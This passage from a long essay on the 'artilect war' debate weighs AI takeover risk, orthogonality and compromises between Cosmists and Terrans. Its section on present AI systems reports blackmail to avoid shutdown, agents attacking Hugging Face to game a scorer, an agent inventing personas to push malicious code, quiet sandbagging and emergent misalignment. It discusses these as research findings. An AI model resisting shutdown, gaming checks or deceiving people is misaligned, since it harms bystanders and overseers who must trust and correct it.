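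Humanity's record gives this argument mixed support. We spend billions of dollars a year on conservation, yet we continue to drive species to extinction, partly because saving them costs much more than a billionth of our income. A superintelligence that had the whole Sun to use could spare us by giving up a much smaller share of its resources.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would have to care about us in exactly the right way for us to fare well. An AI that wanted people to be free and get what they want might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold us to the values of the 2020s for ever, or count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. An AI that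 liked humans might also want to edit us, just as conservationists might edit mosquitoes that kill children.

Christiano answers that ordinary kindness includes noticing whether the other party wants your help. If a weaker species told us it considered our plan as bad as murder, most people would try something else. This argument is persuasive about death, because an AI that cared at all about our wishes could hardly miss our wish to stay alive. It is less persuasive about freedom or a good life, which people understand in different ways.

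Slight kindness might well save our lives, but nobody can show that an AI would have it. Christiano thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, which he considers unacceptable. Another commenter on Soares's essay gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone. Those figures imply a one-in-three chance that a takeover would cause extinction, although the commenter later thought extinction notably less likely.

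Christiano thinks AI is less likely to kill people out of pure indifference than because of conflict. An AI at war with another AI might seize resources from humans because a lead of a few days could decide the war. A weaker AI might kill people because it had no safer way to take control.

Rapid growth could also make the Earth uninhabitable by accident. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. If machines used fusion to double that every year, after nine years their waste heat would equal about 8% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, enough to warm the planet by roughly 5 °C. The machines might do this damage before they had enough resources to spare us by giving up only a small share.

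### Gratitude, space and trade

Being made by something doesn't by itself produce gratitude, so machines might not love us as children love their parents, despite some people's hopes. Evolution made us, and we use contraception without feeling that we have betrayed it. Training on human writing might give machines some affection for us, and how present systems treat people is some evidence of whether it does. But developers would have to make sure that the affection was real and lasting.

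De Garis's expectation that advanced artilects would leave for the cosmos offers another hope, but he added in 1989 that they might come back.

They would also have good reason to start with our Sun. *On Eating the Sun* points out that it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and by Lloyd's limit more mass allows more computation. Even at a tenth of the speed of light, a trip to the next star would take more than 40 years. Some machines could settle other stars while others stayed here, just as Europeans settled America without emptying Europe. But a slightly kind machine could still spare the Sun and use other stars.

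Trade might protect us even from machines that weren't kind. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia can have the same food for 25 hours of work and Sylvania for 45.

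But this argument only compares trading with leaving each other alone. Freedonia might do even better by taking Sylvania's land. Horses could still pull carts after cars and tractors arrived, but their work was often worth less than the hay they ate. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million in 1960.

Unlike horses, people have legal rights. Someone who can't earn a living may still own a house, and if AIs relied on the same courts to enforce agreements with each other, they would have a reason to respect that ownership. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill recommends training AIs to be very averse to risk, paying them for their work, and creating institutions that let humans make credible contracts with them. Suppose a machine has a secure income, values ruling the galaxy only 10% more than that income, and would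 lose everything if it tried to take over and failed. A takeover would be worth attempting only if its chance of success was above 91%.

This could help a lot while machines still need us or might lose to us. But developers would have to give the machines that attitude to risk, so the plan depends on alignment at least partly succeeding. It would stop working once the machines were almost sure of winning and could enforce contracts among themselves.

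### Would a wiser machine be more moral?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. To be beyond human control, a superintelligence must have general intelligence, the ability to outdo us in practically every intellectual task. But the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. Humans can reflect on their goals and revise them for ethical reasons. A machine with general intelligence should be able to do this too, so it might conclude that making paperclips doesn't justify killing people.

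Häggström accepts that a superintelligence could reason about ethics better than we can, but asks why it would care about its conclusions. A machine whose only goal was to win at Go could agree that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments and still prefer to win. He thinks people change their goals partly because they don't know what they really want.

His reply works best for a machine with one clear goal. AI systems that learn from human writing may have goals as muddled as ours, and reflecting on those goals could change the systems a great deal. But it wouldn't necessarily make them kinder, since some people have reasoned their way to terrible conclusions.

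Häggström says greater intelligence would guarantee moral behaviour only if three things were true: there is an objective morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and discovering it makes the agent act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". All three claims are controversial. In a survey of professional philosophers that David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2014, 56% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but only 35% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate. Häggström doubts that all three claims are true but can't rule it out, so he thinks the possibility reduces the danger without removing it.

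Even a machine that discovered the true morality and obeyed it might destroy humanity. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers whether the best world is the one with the most pleasure. A moral machine would then turn all available matter into "hedonium", his name for matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so the machine would take us apart along with everything else.

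As a compromise, Bostrom suggests giving nearly the whole accessible universe to hedonium and keeping the Milky Way for humans and other animals. That would leave about 100 billion galaxies for pleasure. But a machine that cared only about total pleasure would refuse, because sparing our galaxy would reduce the total by one part in 100 billion.

Müller and Cannon concede that the true morality might require our extinction, but say that calling extinction a risk would then miss the point. A strict Cosmist could agree. Terrans would reply that a machine that ignored people's right to go on living would be making a moral mistake. If they are right, a truly moral machine would leave us alone, at least until it had asked our permission.

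## How do present AI systems behave towards people?

Christiano guesses that powerful machines might care about us a little. Nobody can test this on an artilect, but researchers can test whether today's language models show any concern for people, and how easily they stop showing it. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 added unplanned evidence.

### What models say a life is worth

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two states of the world they would prefer, and let them answer only "A" or "B". The options came from a list of 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a pet parrot. The researchers gave each outcome x an average score μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and adjusted these numbers until this formula matched the model's choices as closely as possible:

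P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x scores 1 higher than y on average and the square root also equals 1, the model should choose x 84% of the time. The formula fitted larger models better, and those models rarely contradicted themselves by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people saved in each country and fitted a curve, a ln N + b, to the scores for saving N people. They used these curves to calculate how many lives in one country scored the same as one life in another. By this measure, GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also seemed to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

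The logarithm makes modest differences in score look dramatic when they are expressed as exchange rates. If a is 1 for both countries, a difference of 2.3 in b gives an exchange rate of ten to one, because ln 10 is about 2.3. If a is 0.5 for both, a difference of 1.15 gives the same rate.

The wording of the question matters even more. The original questions offered a choice between, for example, 600 Christians saved and 500 Muslims saved, without mentioning what would happen to the other group. A reader who reran the published code got a rate of 6.2 American lives per Japanese life. When he stated that the people in the other group would die, the rate fell to 1.7. Mazeika replied that he had meant the models to compare two pieces of news about the world. He agreed that the models had no single set of values, and said that letting them reason before answering brought the rates much closer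 to one.

The same reader also questioned the selfishness result. A smaller version of GPT-4o valued healthy years for "you" far more than healthy years for "you (an AI assistant)", so it may not have taken "you" to mean an AI.

Another problem is that a forced choice leaves no way to answer that all lives are equal. *Utility Engineering* treats a model's habit of picking the first option as a sign of indifference, and averages its answers over both orders of the options. But *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o could choose a neutral option, it consistently valued lives equally.

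Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated this kind of test on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They embedded the same choices in different tasks, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The models' broad priorities stayed the same, but the typical exchange rate between two outcomes changed by a factor of 2.47. A change of that size could turn a rate of 1.7 into 0.7, reversing the preference.

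These results make it hard to believe that GPT-4o secretly placed little value on American lives. They aren't very reassuring, though, because a model whose values change with the task might treat people fairly in a safety test and unfairly elsewhere.

### Do those preferences affect what models do?

If a model really wanted one outcome more than another, it might work harder to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first worked out how each model ranked outcomes, much as Mazeika and colleagues had done, and found the rankings just as consistent. Then they asked each model to enter a writing competition whose sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if the entry won. The model had ranked that outcome high for one entry and low for another. Three other models judged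 the entries without knowing which was which.

Entries written for a favoured outcome won 51.2% of the time, which was within the margin of error of 50%. When the researchers simply urged the models to do their best, the resulting entries won 76.8% of the time, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognise it.

The rankings therefore don't seem to be hidden goals that the models work towards. They could still do a lot of harm, for example by biasing the models' advice, which takes no extra effort. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did match the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused.

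### A taste for machine-written text

Some people may lose out to machines because other machines make the decisions. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024 preprint; later version in *PNAS*, 2025), Walter Laurito, Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave language models pairs of descriptions of the same kind of item, such as a product or an academic paper. A person had written one description and a model the other. The models mostly chose the item with the model-written description.

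The model-written descriptions might simply have been better, so the researchers also asked people to choose and looked for cases where the models preferred those descriptions more strongly than people did. That comparison depends on having enough human judges with typical tastes, and the researchers later discussed the judges in an exchange of letters in *PNAS*.

If the bias is real, it seems to reflect a preference for a style the models share rather than loyalty. A model that favoured itself would choose its own text more often than other models chose that text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a re-analysis of the data, reports no detectable difference of this kind. The models may share the preference because they learned from similar writing.

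Humans could lose income and influence even if no machine intends it. For example, if companies let models shortlist job applicants, someone who wrote their own letter might lose to someone who paid for a model to write it. This would be a lesser harm than extermination.

### Bad code and world domination

In "Emergent Misalignment" (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. The examples contained nothing about humans and machines. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were hostile or harmful, and in some it said that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

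The same code had no such effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. So the model seems to have learned something about the character of an assistant that would secretly harm its user, and applied it to other subjects.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that later researchers got similar results when they trained models from three other families on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. A model trained this way can still refuse a directly harmful request. The damage also varies by question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before the extra training helped to predict which questions it would later answer badly.

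Producing text that says AIs should rule is very different from trying to rule. The experiment is worrying mainly because the researchers got a hostile model without asking for one. However, researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour largely reversed the change. De Garis feared that an artilect's sympathy might vanish when it rewrote itself. In present models, training can accidentally remove concern for people, but it can also restore it.

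### What agents did when they got stuck

Models increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with software tools. In the 2025 experiment "Agentic Misalignment", Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, gave 16 models control of email at a fictional company. In one version, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. In a more extreme version, most of the models cancelled an emergency call that would have saved the executive's life.

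The researchers designed these scenarios to leave few good options, and a model might have treated them as fiction. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55% of the time when it wrote that it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was in a test. So at least for this model, treating the scenario as fiction doesn't explain the blackmail.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing thousands of agents on computer-security problems when about 700 of them joined an attack that harmed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let outside investigators read the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and written reasoning. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

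Many of the agents had problems that were impossible to solve because of mistakes in the test. They set out to fool the automatic scorer and sought Hugging Face's data to find out how it worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 mentioned getting information about the scorer, or access to it, as a reason. Another AI sorted these reasons, and METR didn't have time to check its work in detail. The scorer didn't run the check that the agents were trying to get past.

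The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. But these doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In all the records, METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

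Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a security test in which agents had access to the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

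AISI ran the test 122 times across seven models and found unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. One was a run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other nine were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five. AISI had switched off some safety filters, as it usually does to find out what a model can do.

### Indifference, bad instructions or a score?

Bad instructions partly explain both incidents. METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, and AISI had accidentally led some agents to believe they couldn't succeed within the rules. AISI also hadn't told them to leave strangers alone. But in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had everything it needed to solve the problem properly. A human contractor with an impossible job would normally report it, and wouldn't need a written rule against inventing people to deceive a stranger.

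The agents' reasons suggest more clearly that they were pursuing a score. AISI likewise concluded that its agent acted as it did to complete the task. None of the motives METR lists suggests that the agents wanted to hurt anyone.

An agent can pursue a score and also be indifferent to people, like a farmer who ploughs up field mice because he wants the land. The key question is how much weight the agent gives to the people in its way. The agents at Hugging Face seem to have given them some, since some agents held back. One asked the others whether to email a real researcher, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be manipulative. But usually even a vague hope of learning something about the scorer outweighed the agents' concern for people.

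The agents were more generous to each other. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results might help the rest. This shows that present systems can act to their own detriment to help others, though here they were helping other machines cheat better.

We also can't infer how the agents would have treated human lives. They damaged a company's security, and many people who would break into a computer wouldn't kill anyone. AISI's technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, even calls it "uncertain" whether the agent in AISI's test knew its victims were real.

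### Evidence of concern

Present systems behave well most of the time. In AISI's test, the agents took no unsanctioned action in 112 of the 122 runs, although they had open internet access and fewer filters than usual. AISI saw no clear sign of such actions outside testing.

Models also give weight to people's experiences when they have nothing to lose themselves. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), people decided whether a human or an AI should do a task, knowing how accurate each would be and how much the human would enjoy it. About 35 points of enjoyment made up for a 10-point difference in accuracy. Most of the language models in the study also gave up some accuracy for the worker's enjoyment. The models weren't giving up anything of their own, whereas an agent that spared Hugging Face had to give up a possible route to a better score.

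Zhou and Ackerman told models that a winning entry would fund a harmful cause. Some models refused to write anything. Excluding those refusals, the entries were worse than usual, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no cause attached. For grant proposals, the figure was about 30%. It is good that models help harmful causes less, but it would be safer if they said so openly, because a model that quietly does bad work for a cause it rejects could do the same to people trying to correct it.

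*Utility Engineering* also found that larger models generally chose against outcomes that would give an AI power through force. This tendency grew with capability, though there were exceptions. The result is reassuring, but it received less attention than the exchange rates.

Present models understand people well enough to predict what would harm them. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would choose. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A machine that cares about people could use this knowledge to work out what would be good for us, though the result doesn't show that GPT-5.4 cares about anyone.

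Developers can also improve behaviour on purpose. In 2025, OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research trained two models to reason about rules against deception before acting. In tests designed to elicit covert rule-breaking, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other. The trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which probably explains some of the improvement. Ten months later, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, though the company may not have trained them in the same way.

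The same problem affects system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. Trhlik and colleagues point out that in a recent Anthropic card, the model's preferences changed substantially depending on who asked and how. A good result in a system card is therefore much better evidence of how the model behaves in situations like the test than in other situations.

### From assistants to artilects

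All of this evidence concerns assistants that companies trained to be helpful and that people can still switch off. A new employee on probation may behave perfectly because he is honest or because he wants to keep his job, and his employer may not find out which until he has the keys to the safe. Present systems haven't had comparable power. The most informative test would be to give a machine the power to take over and see whether it does, but if it did, nobody could run the test again.

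Much of these models' apparent concern for people presumably comes from human writing and later training, so artilects that evolved on their own, as de Garis pictured them, might have none.

Trends across models of different sizes are slightly better evidence about the future than any one model's behaviour, but these trends are mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models disliked coercive power more. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed, which helps us only if those values are good. Both trends come from models' answers to questions, and no trend among models weaker than humans provides much evidence about minds trillions of times more capable.

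Bad behaviour is more informative than good behaviour, however. We would expect a trained assistant to be polite whether its concern for people was deep or shallow, so politeness is weak evidence of deep concern. We would expect an assistant with deep concern to be less likely than one with shallow concern to deceive a stranger for the sake of a test. The evidence of deception is limited, though, because the testers gave agents unusual freedom and people report disasters more often than uneventful results.

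Suppose you initially think there is a 50% chance that present training produces only shallow concern for people. If you expect everyday good behaviour 90% of the time from shallow concern and 95% of the time from deep concern, seeing it lowers your estimate only to about 49%. If incidents like those of July 2026 are twice as likely when concern is shallow, they then raise it to about 65%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that superintelligent successors would inherit whatever concern present training produces, and that otherwise your estimate for them would stay at 50%. Your estimate of the chance that they would have only shallow concern for us would then be about 58%.

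The inputs are invented, and someone who mostly blames the testers for the incidents would end up closer to 50%. But a careful reader should become somewhat more worried, above all about a successor that harms people because they are in the way of its task. The evidence gives less support to de Garis's picture of gods who find us as uninteresting as mosquitoes, since the agents understood that other people's property was at stake and some of them hesitated. It also gives Cosmists no reason to expect that more intelligent machines will have the concern these agents lacked, because the changes in concern that researchers have produced so far came from training.

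## Are there options between building successors and forbidding them?

De Garis says humanity faces a binary choice, to build artilects or not. Still, his 2001 book considers eight ways humanity might avoid a catastrophe, though he finds none of them very probable. Others are more hopeful, and suggest that people could become the machines, build them far away, share the universe with them, keep AI as a tool or a neighbour, or wait.

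### Becoming the machines

De Garis's Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known supporter of merging with machines. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that tiny robots in our brains will connect us to computers in the 2030s, and that this merger will make us a million times more intelligent by 2045. Merging would give Cosmists the godlike minds they want while preserving, at least in name, the human future that Terrans want.

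De Garis objects, as in his example of the baby, that the added parts would swamp the person. By his figures, if someone added a few cubic centimetres of atomic-scale circuitry to their brain, the human part would do only one part in 10²³ of the thinking. If they added only a cubic millimetre, the human part would do roughly one part in 10²⁰. He calls the result an "artilect in human disguise" and expects it to get frustrated with its human body and leave it.

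But a machine part could do most of a person's processing without making up most of the self. A phone does arithmetic billions of times faster than its owner without changing who she is. It matters more whether the human part still decides what the machine part is for. Getting a far more capable system to keep serving a slower mind's aims is the alignment problem again, within one person.

Kurzweil thinks gradual change would preserve the person, since our bodies already replace most of their material over time. Suppose an implant starts with the same capacity as the brain and doubles it every year. The brain's share of the total falls below 1% after seven years and reaches de Garis's one part in 10²³ after about 76. The person could stop expanding the implant at any point, but after 20 years it would be doing a million times as much thinking as the brain, including the thinking about whether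 to stop.

Terrans have a different complaint. In the 2008 paper, de Garis writes that they would see little difference between an advanced Cyborg and an artilect, because both would be far more powerful than humans. Cyborgs who looked human would make Terrans even more suspicious. A Cyborg would start with human sympathies, but these haven't stopped unenhanced people from becoming tyrants. De Garis also points out that rich countries could afford to convert people into Cyborgs sooner than poor ones, so people who converted late or refused would live among far cleverer neighbours.

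Brain implants in 2026 are far from letting people merge with AI. Most are experimental medical devices. Neuralink's implant has about 1,000 electrodes and lets paralysed people control a computer by thinking about moving. The company reported 21 trial participants in January, and its first patient controlled a cursor at about 8 bits a second. Other implants turn attempted speech into text. None makes a healthy person more intelligent. AI is improving much faster than implants are, so superintelligence may well arrive before anyone can merge with it.

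Uploading would avoid the slow connection by copying the whole mind into a computer. De Garis thought in 2001 that an adequate scan might take 50 years or more to develop, and he expected many people to want one because it offered immortality. He also thought Terrans might object less to an upload if its human part remained dominant. In 2024, scientists published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has more than 600,000 times as many. Even a complete wiring diagram wouldn't show everything a simulation needs, such as how strongly each connection acts.

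Even a perfect scan might not let you survive as the copy. If the scan didn't harm you, a digital copy would remember your life, but you would still grow old and die. It is hard to see why destroying your brain during the scan would turn the copy into you. Someone who thinks a person is a pattern of memories and character may still count the copy as survival, but many Terrans wouldn't.

### Building them far from Earth

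In his 1989 essay, de Garis suggested transporting whole populations of Cosmist scientists and technicians to a distant planet, where they could build artilects and "suffer the consequences". The Terrans would keep the Earth. The plan partly answers the objection about consent, since the volunteers would face the danger first, though any children born in the colony wouldn't have volunteered.

He saw immediately that the artilects might come back and could easily overcome whatever defences the Terrans had built. In the 2001 book, his Terrans say that distance wouldn't reduce their fear at all and that they would forbid artilects even in deep space.

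Distance would give Earth some time. If the colony were 100 light years away and its ships travelled at a tenth of the speed of light, the journey back to Earth would take 1,000 years. But a radio message would take only 100 years. An artilect could send plans for another artilect, along with a cure for some disease as a reward for building it, and would need to persuade only one capable group on Earth.

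The plan also depends on technology that may take much longer to develop than superintelligence. Nobody has travelled much farther than the Moon. If governments banned artilects until a spaceship could carry a colony to another star, Cosmists might have to wait centuries. An asteroid would be easier to get to, but artilects there could easily reach us.

Terrans who trusted artilects to stay away would have little reason to fear them. For anyone who doesn't trust them, the plan offers a delay before they come and perhaps some warning.

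### Dividing the universe

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a compromise that would use nearly all the accessible universe for hedonium and keep the Milky Way for humans and other animals. He explains in *Science AMA series* that an AI might produce hedonium by building highly efficient computers and running euphoric digital minds on them. The compromise relies on the size of the universe instead of the difficulty of crossing it. A Cosmist who values pleasure would give up very little, and Terrans would get far more room than they could use for a very long time.

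Baum and Owe (2022) develop a more general version in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*. They would preserve the Earth and some region around it, and rearrange the rest of the cosmos to have as much moral value as possible. They leave open where the boundary should be and what counts as valuable. They argue that neither side would lose much, since the preserved region could be a tiny part of the cosmos, and life on Earth has interacted little with anything beyond the Solar System apart from sending out five probes and looking at the stars.

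Some people would reject the division because they want to leave distant planets and stars in their natural state. Baum and Owe doubt that this state is worth so much. Hardly anyone would think it good to turn the Earth into a dead planet, so Baum and Owe think it would be good to turn dead planets into something more like the Earth. Others would say that the Earth should be optimised too. Baum and Owe can't rule this out, and they consider the case for their compromise strong but not definitive.

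Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, presses the second objection against Bostrom. Suppose the Milky Way could hold either 10²⁴ beings who thrive or 10⁴⁵ who are even happier. Bostrom would choose the first option and say that this is consistent with placing great weight on morality, because the other galaxies would still contain so much pleasure. But his choice affects only our galaxy, so Häggström thinks the others are irrelevant. He compares Bostrom's defence to excusing a murder on the grounds that over seven billion other people are still alive. (He admits that he shares Bostrom's preference for keeping the galaxy.)

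This is a good objection if morality requires us to produce as much pleasure as possible. A smaller preserve wouldn't answer it. The Milky Way has at least 10¹¹ stars, so by Häggström's figures, keeping only the Sun could still prevent up to 10³⁴ happy lives. But a better reason for a preserve is that people already live here and have a right to go on living. That right doesn't depend on what happens in other galaxies. It suggests a preserve big enough for them and their descendants, which might be much smaller than the Milky Way.

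Nobody has explained how humans could enforce the boundary. Baum and Owe imagine a genie that grants one wish, can do anything physics allows, and does no moral reasoning of its own. A machine that obedient would be aligned, and wouldn't be an artilect by de Garis's 1990 definition. We could therefore plausibly ask an obedient superintelligence to divide the universe, but this wouldn't protect us from a superintelligence that disobeys us.

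### Keeping AI as a tool

A tool AI would give people answers and leave the decisions to them. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, compared this to Google Maps, which works out a route but doesn't drive the car. In 2025 the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without having goals of its own. Such a machine would give Terrans most of what they want, but it wouldn't give Cosmists a successor, though they might learn new physics from it.

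One difficulty is that people want machines that act. A tool that needs someone to approve each step is slower and more expensive to use than an agent that finishes the job, so AI companies already sell agents. And a programmer can often turn a tool into an agent by connecting its answers to software that carries them out.

De Garis thought that even a machine without access to weapons could gain power. It might discover a cure for cancer and offer it in exchange for access to other machines. This objection assumes that the machine wants something. A tool with no aims beyond answering the current question wouldn't bargain, but its makers would have to be sure that training hadn't given it other aims. A kill switch would be a poor safeguard if the economy depended on the machine. De Garis compared using one to destroying the internet and all the world's computers, which would put millions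 out of work.

One of Hugo de Garis's correspondents wanted to stop just short of artilects by putting each machine in front of a mirror and destroying any that recognised itself. De Garis replied that many Cosmists would consider this murder. The mirror test is also a bad test of whether a machine is dangerous or conscious. A small reef fish, the cleaner wrasse, has passed a version of it, and an engineer could program a simple robot to pass.

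### Living beside digital minds

If some machines turned out to be conscious, using them as tools might be a kind of slavery. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) ask how humans could live with digital minds that have moral claims of their own. They call a mind a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. A digital mind might live for thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, or feel pleasure as intense as our worst pain. It might also cost far less to keep alive than a human body.

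Shulman and Bostrom also mention how quickly digital minds could reproduce. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that this seems to conflate the idea that a single digital mind could have a stronger claim than a person with the idea that a large number of them together could. The combined claim of many minds would be enough to cause political trouble, even if each mind were no happier than we are.

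Suppose a country gives a million digital minds the vote and an equal share of a basic income, and their number doubles every month. After 13 months there would be about as many of them as there are people on Earth, and after 23 months about a thousand times as many. If the fund stayed the same size and covered everyone on Earth, each person's payment would fall to about a thousandth of its original amount. The digital minds could also outvote us on whether to change the rules.

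Treating digital minds worse because they are digital would be unfair, so Shulman and Bostrom look for rules we would accept for ourselves. They imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Governments would surely limit this, perhaps by requiring parents to set aside enough money for each child first. If people could copy themselves, the law might make them share one vote with their copies. The same rules could fairly apply to digital minds that reproduce in these ways.

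Shulman and Bostrom also suggest dividing resources so that super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%. On the total view, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think it could also be at least 90% as good for humans as keeping everything, because advanced technology would create so much wealth. For example, 0.01% of the Sun's energy output is about 220,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Cosmists would get a great civilisation of machines. Terrans who mainly want humans to survive and live well would also get most of what they want, but those who want humans to stay dominant would not.

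The hard part is making the deal last. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold it and will design later minds to want the same. This again requires developers to give machines lasting values. It may also be wrong to build a mind so that it will agree to your terms. We teach children to respect their grandparents, but many people would object to engineering a child's genes to guarantee that respect.

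Makers who design a new mind to accept these terms have a partial defence, because it has no earlier preferences for them to override. But its agreement can't show that the terms are fair, since a designer could also make a slave who liked slavery. The terms have to be fair for some other reason, and it helps that they would give the digital minds nearly everything.

### Waiting until we understand more

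Several of these proposals would work only if developers knew how to give machines lasting values, and choosing among the proposals would be easier if we could tell which machines were conscious. These gaps in our knowledge are a reason to wait and learn more. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, begins with an argument for hurrying but then explains why we might lose very little by waiting.

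He estimates that our local supercluster of galaxies contains 10¹³ stars. If a civilisation used each star to power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and simulating a human mind took 10¹⁷ operations a second, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ lives at a time. A century's delay in settling it would therefore lose about 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 3 × 10²⁸ every second. On the total view, this seems to make speed more important than almost anything else.

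But a delay loses only part of the future, and failing to settle space at all would lose nearly all of it. Suppose the resources would last T years, and the chance of ever using them well is p. Waiting D years would raise that chance by Δ. If the value produced each year is constant, waiting is better when

(p + Δ)(T − D) > pT

Galaxies last for billions of years. If a successful future would last just one billion, raising the chance of success by one percentage point would be worth a wait of at least 10 million years, and raising it by one in a million would be worth a wait of a thousand years. Bostrom similarly concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

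A Cosmist who accepts the total view should find this persuasive, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether the future minds are human. Starting a civilisation of artilects a century late would reduce its total value by almost nothing, but all of that value could be lost if the first machines felt nothing and then stopped anyone from building better ones.

However, a Cosmist on the total view would be waiting mainly to learn whether the successors would have good lives, and a Terran to learn whether we would survive. These questions differ because Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could destroy "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, which might not cover machines that killed us and then had wonderful lives.

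Bostrom recognises that the argument is weaker on a person-affecting view, because people alive now might die of old age before advanced technology could save them. This gives Cyborgs a better reason to hurry than strict Cosmists have, since Cyborgs hope to become the machines themselves.

The Cosmist's best reply is that a delay might never end. In 1989 de Garis asked whether a ban on artilects should last forever, and suggested that such a ban might be a "crime" on a cosmic scale. A permanent ban could also meet Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, because it could curtail the potential of intelligent life. Shulman and Bostrom write that, on many views that value creating good new lives, never creating super-beneficiaries would be an existential catastrophe.

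Suppose a temporary ban would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 60%. The Cosmist would still do better not to wait if the chance of the ban becoming permanent were more than one in six. The length of the delay hardly affects this result. But if there were also a 0.1% chance each year of a nuclear war, plague or other disaster that ended civilisation for good, waiting would stop being worthwhile after about 180 years, which is a long time for research but far less than 10 million years.

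In 1974 biologists called for a halt to some genetic engineering experiments, and the following year they agreed on safeguards that let most of the work resume. The pause on commercial whaling has lasted much longer. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend whaling from 1986 and review the decision by 1990, and the suspension is still in force. A pause on artilects could be even harder to lift if, as de Garis expected, enforcing it required a police state that could search the homes of suspected researchers.

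A Cosmist could reasonably support a pause that expired after, say, 20 years unless governments voted to renew it, with funding for research into consciousness and alignment in the meantime. Many Terrans could support it too, as long as they expected to win the vote on renewal. But a Terran who accepts no risk of extermination could never agree to let it expire, because no amount of research would bring the risk to zero.

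## Who holds these views today, and could the dispute lead to war?

De Garis expected any compromise to fail. He pictured two large camps, both certain they were right, fighting a war that would kill billions of people. So far the strict Cosmist camp seems tiny, and many of the people critics put in it hold a weaker view than his.

### What they have actually said

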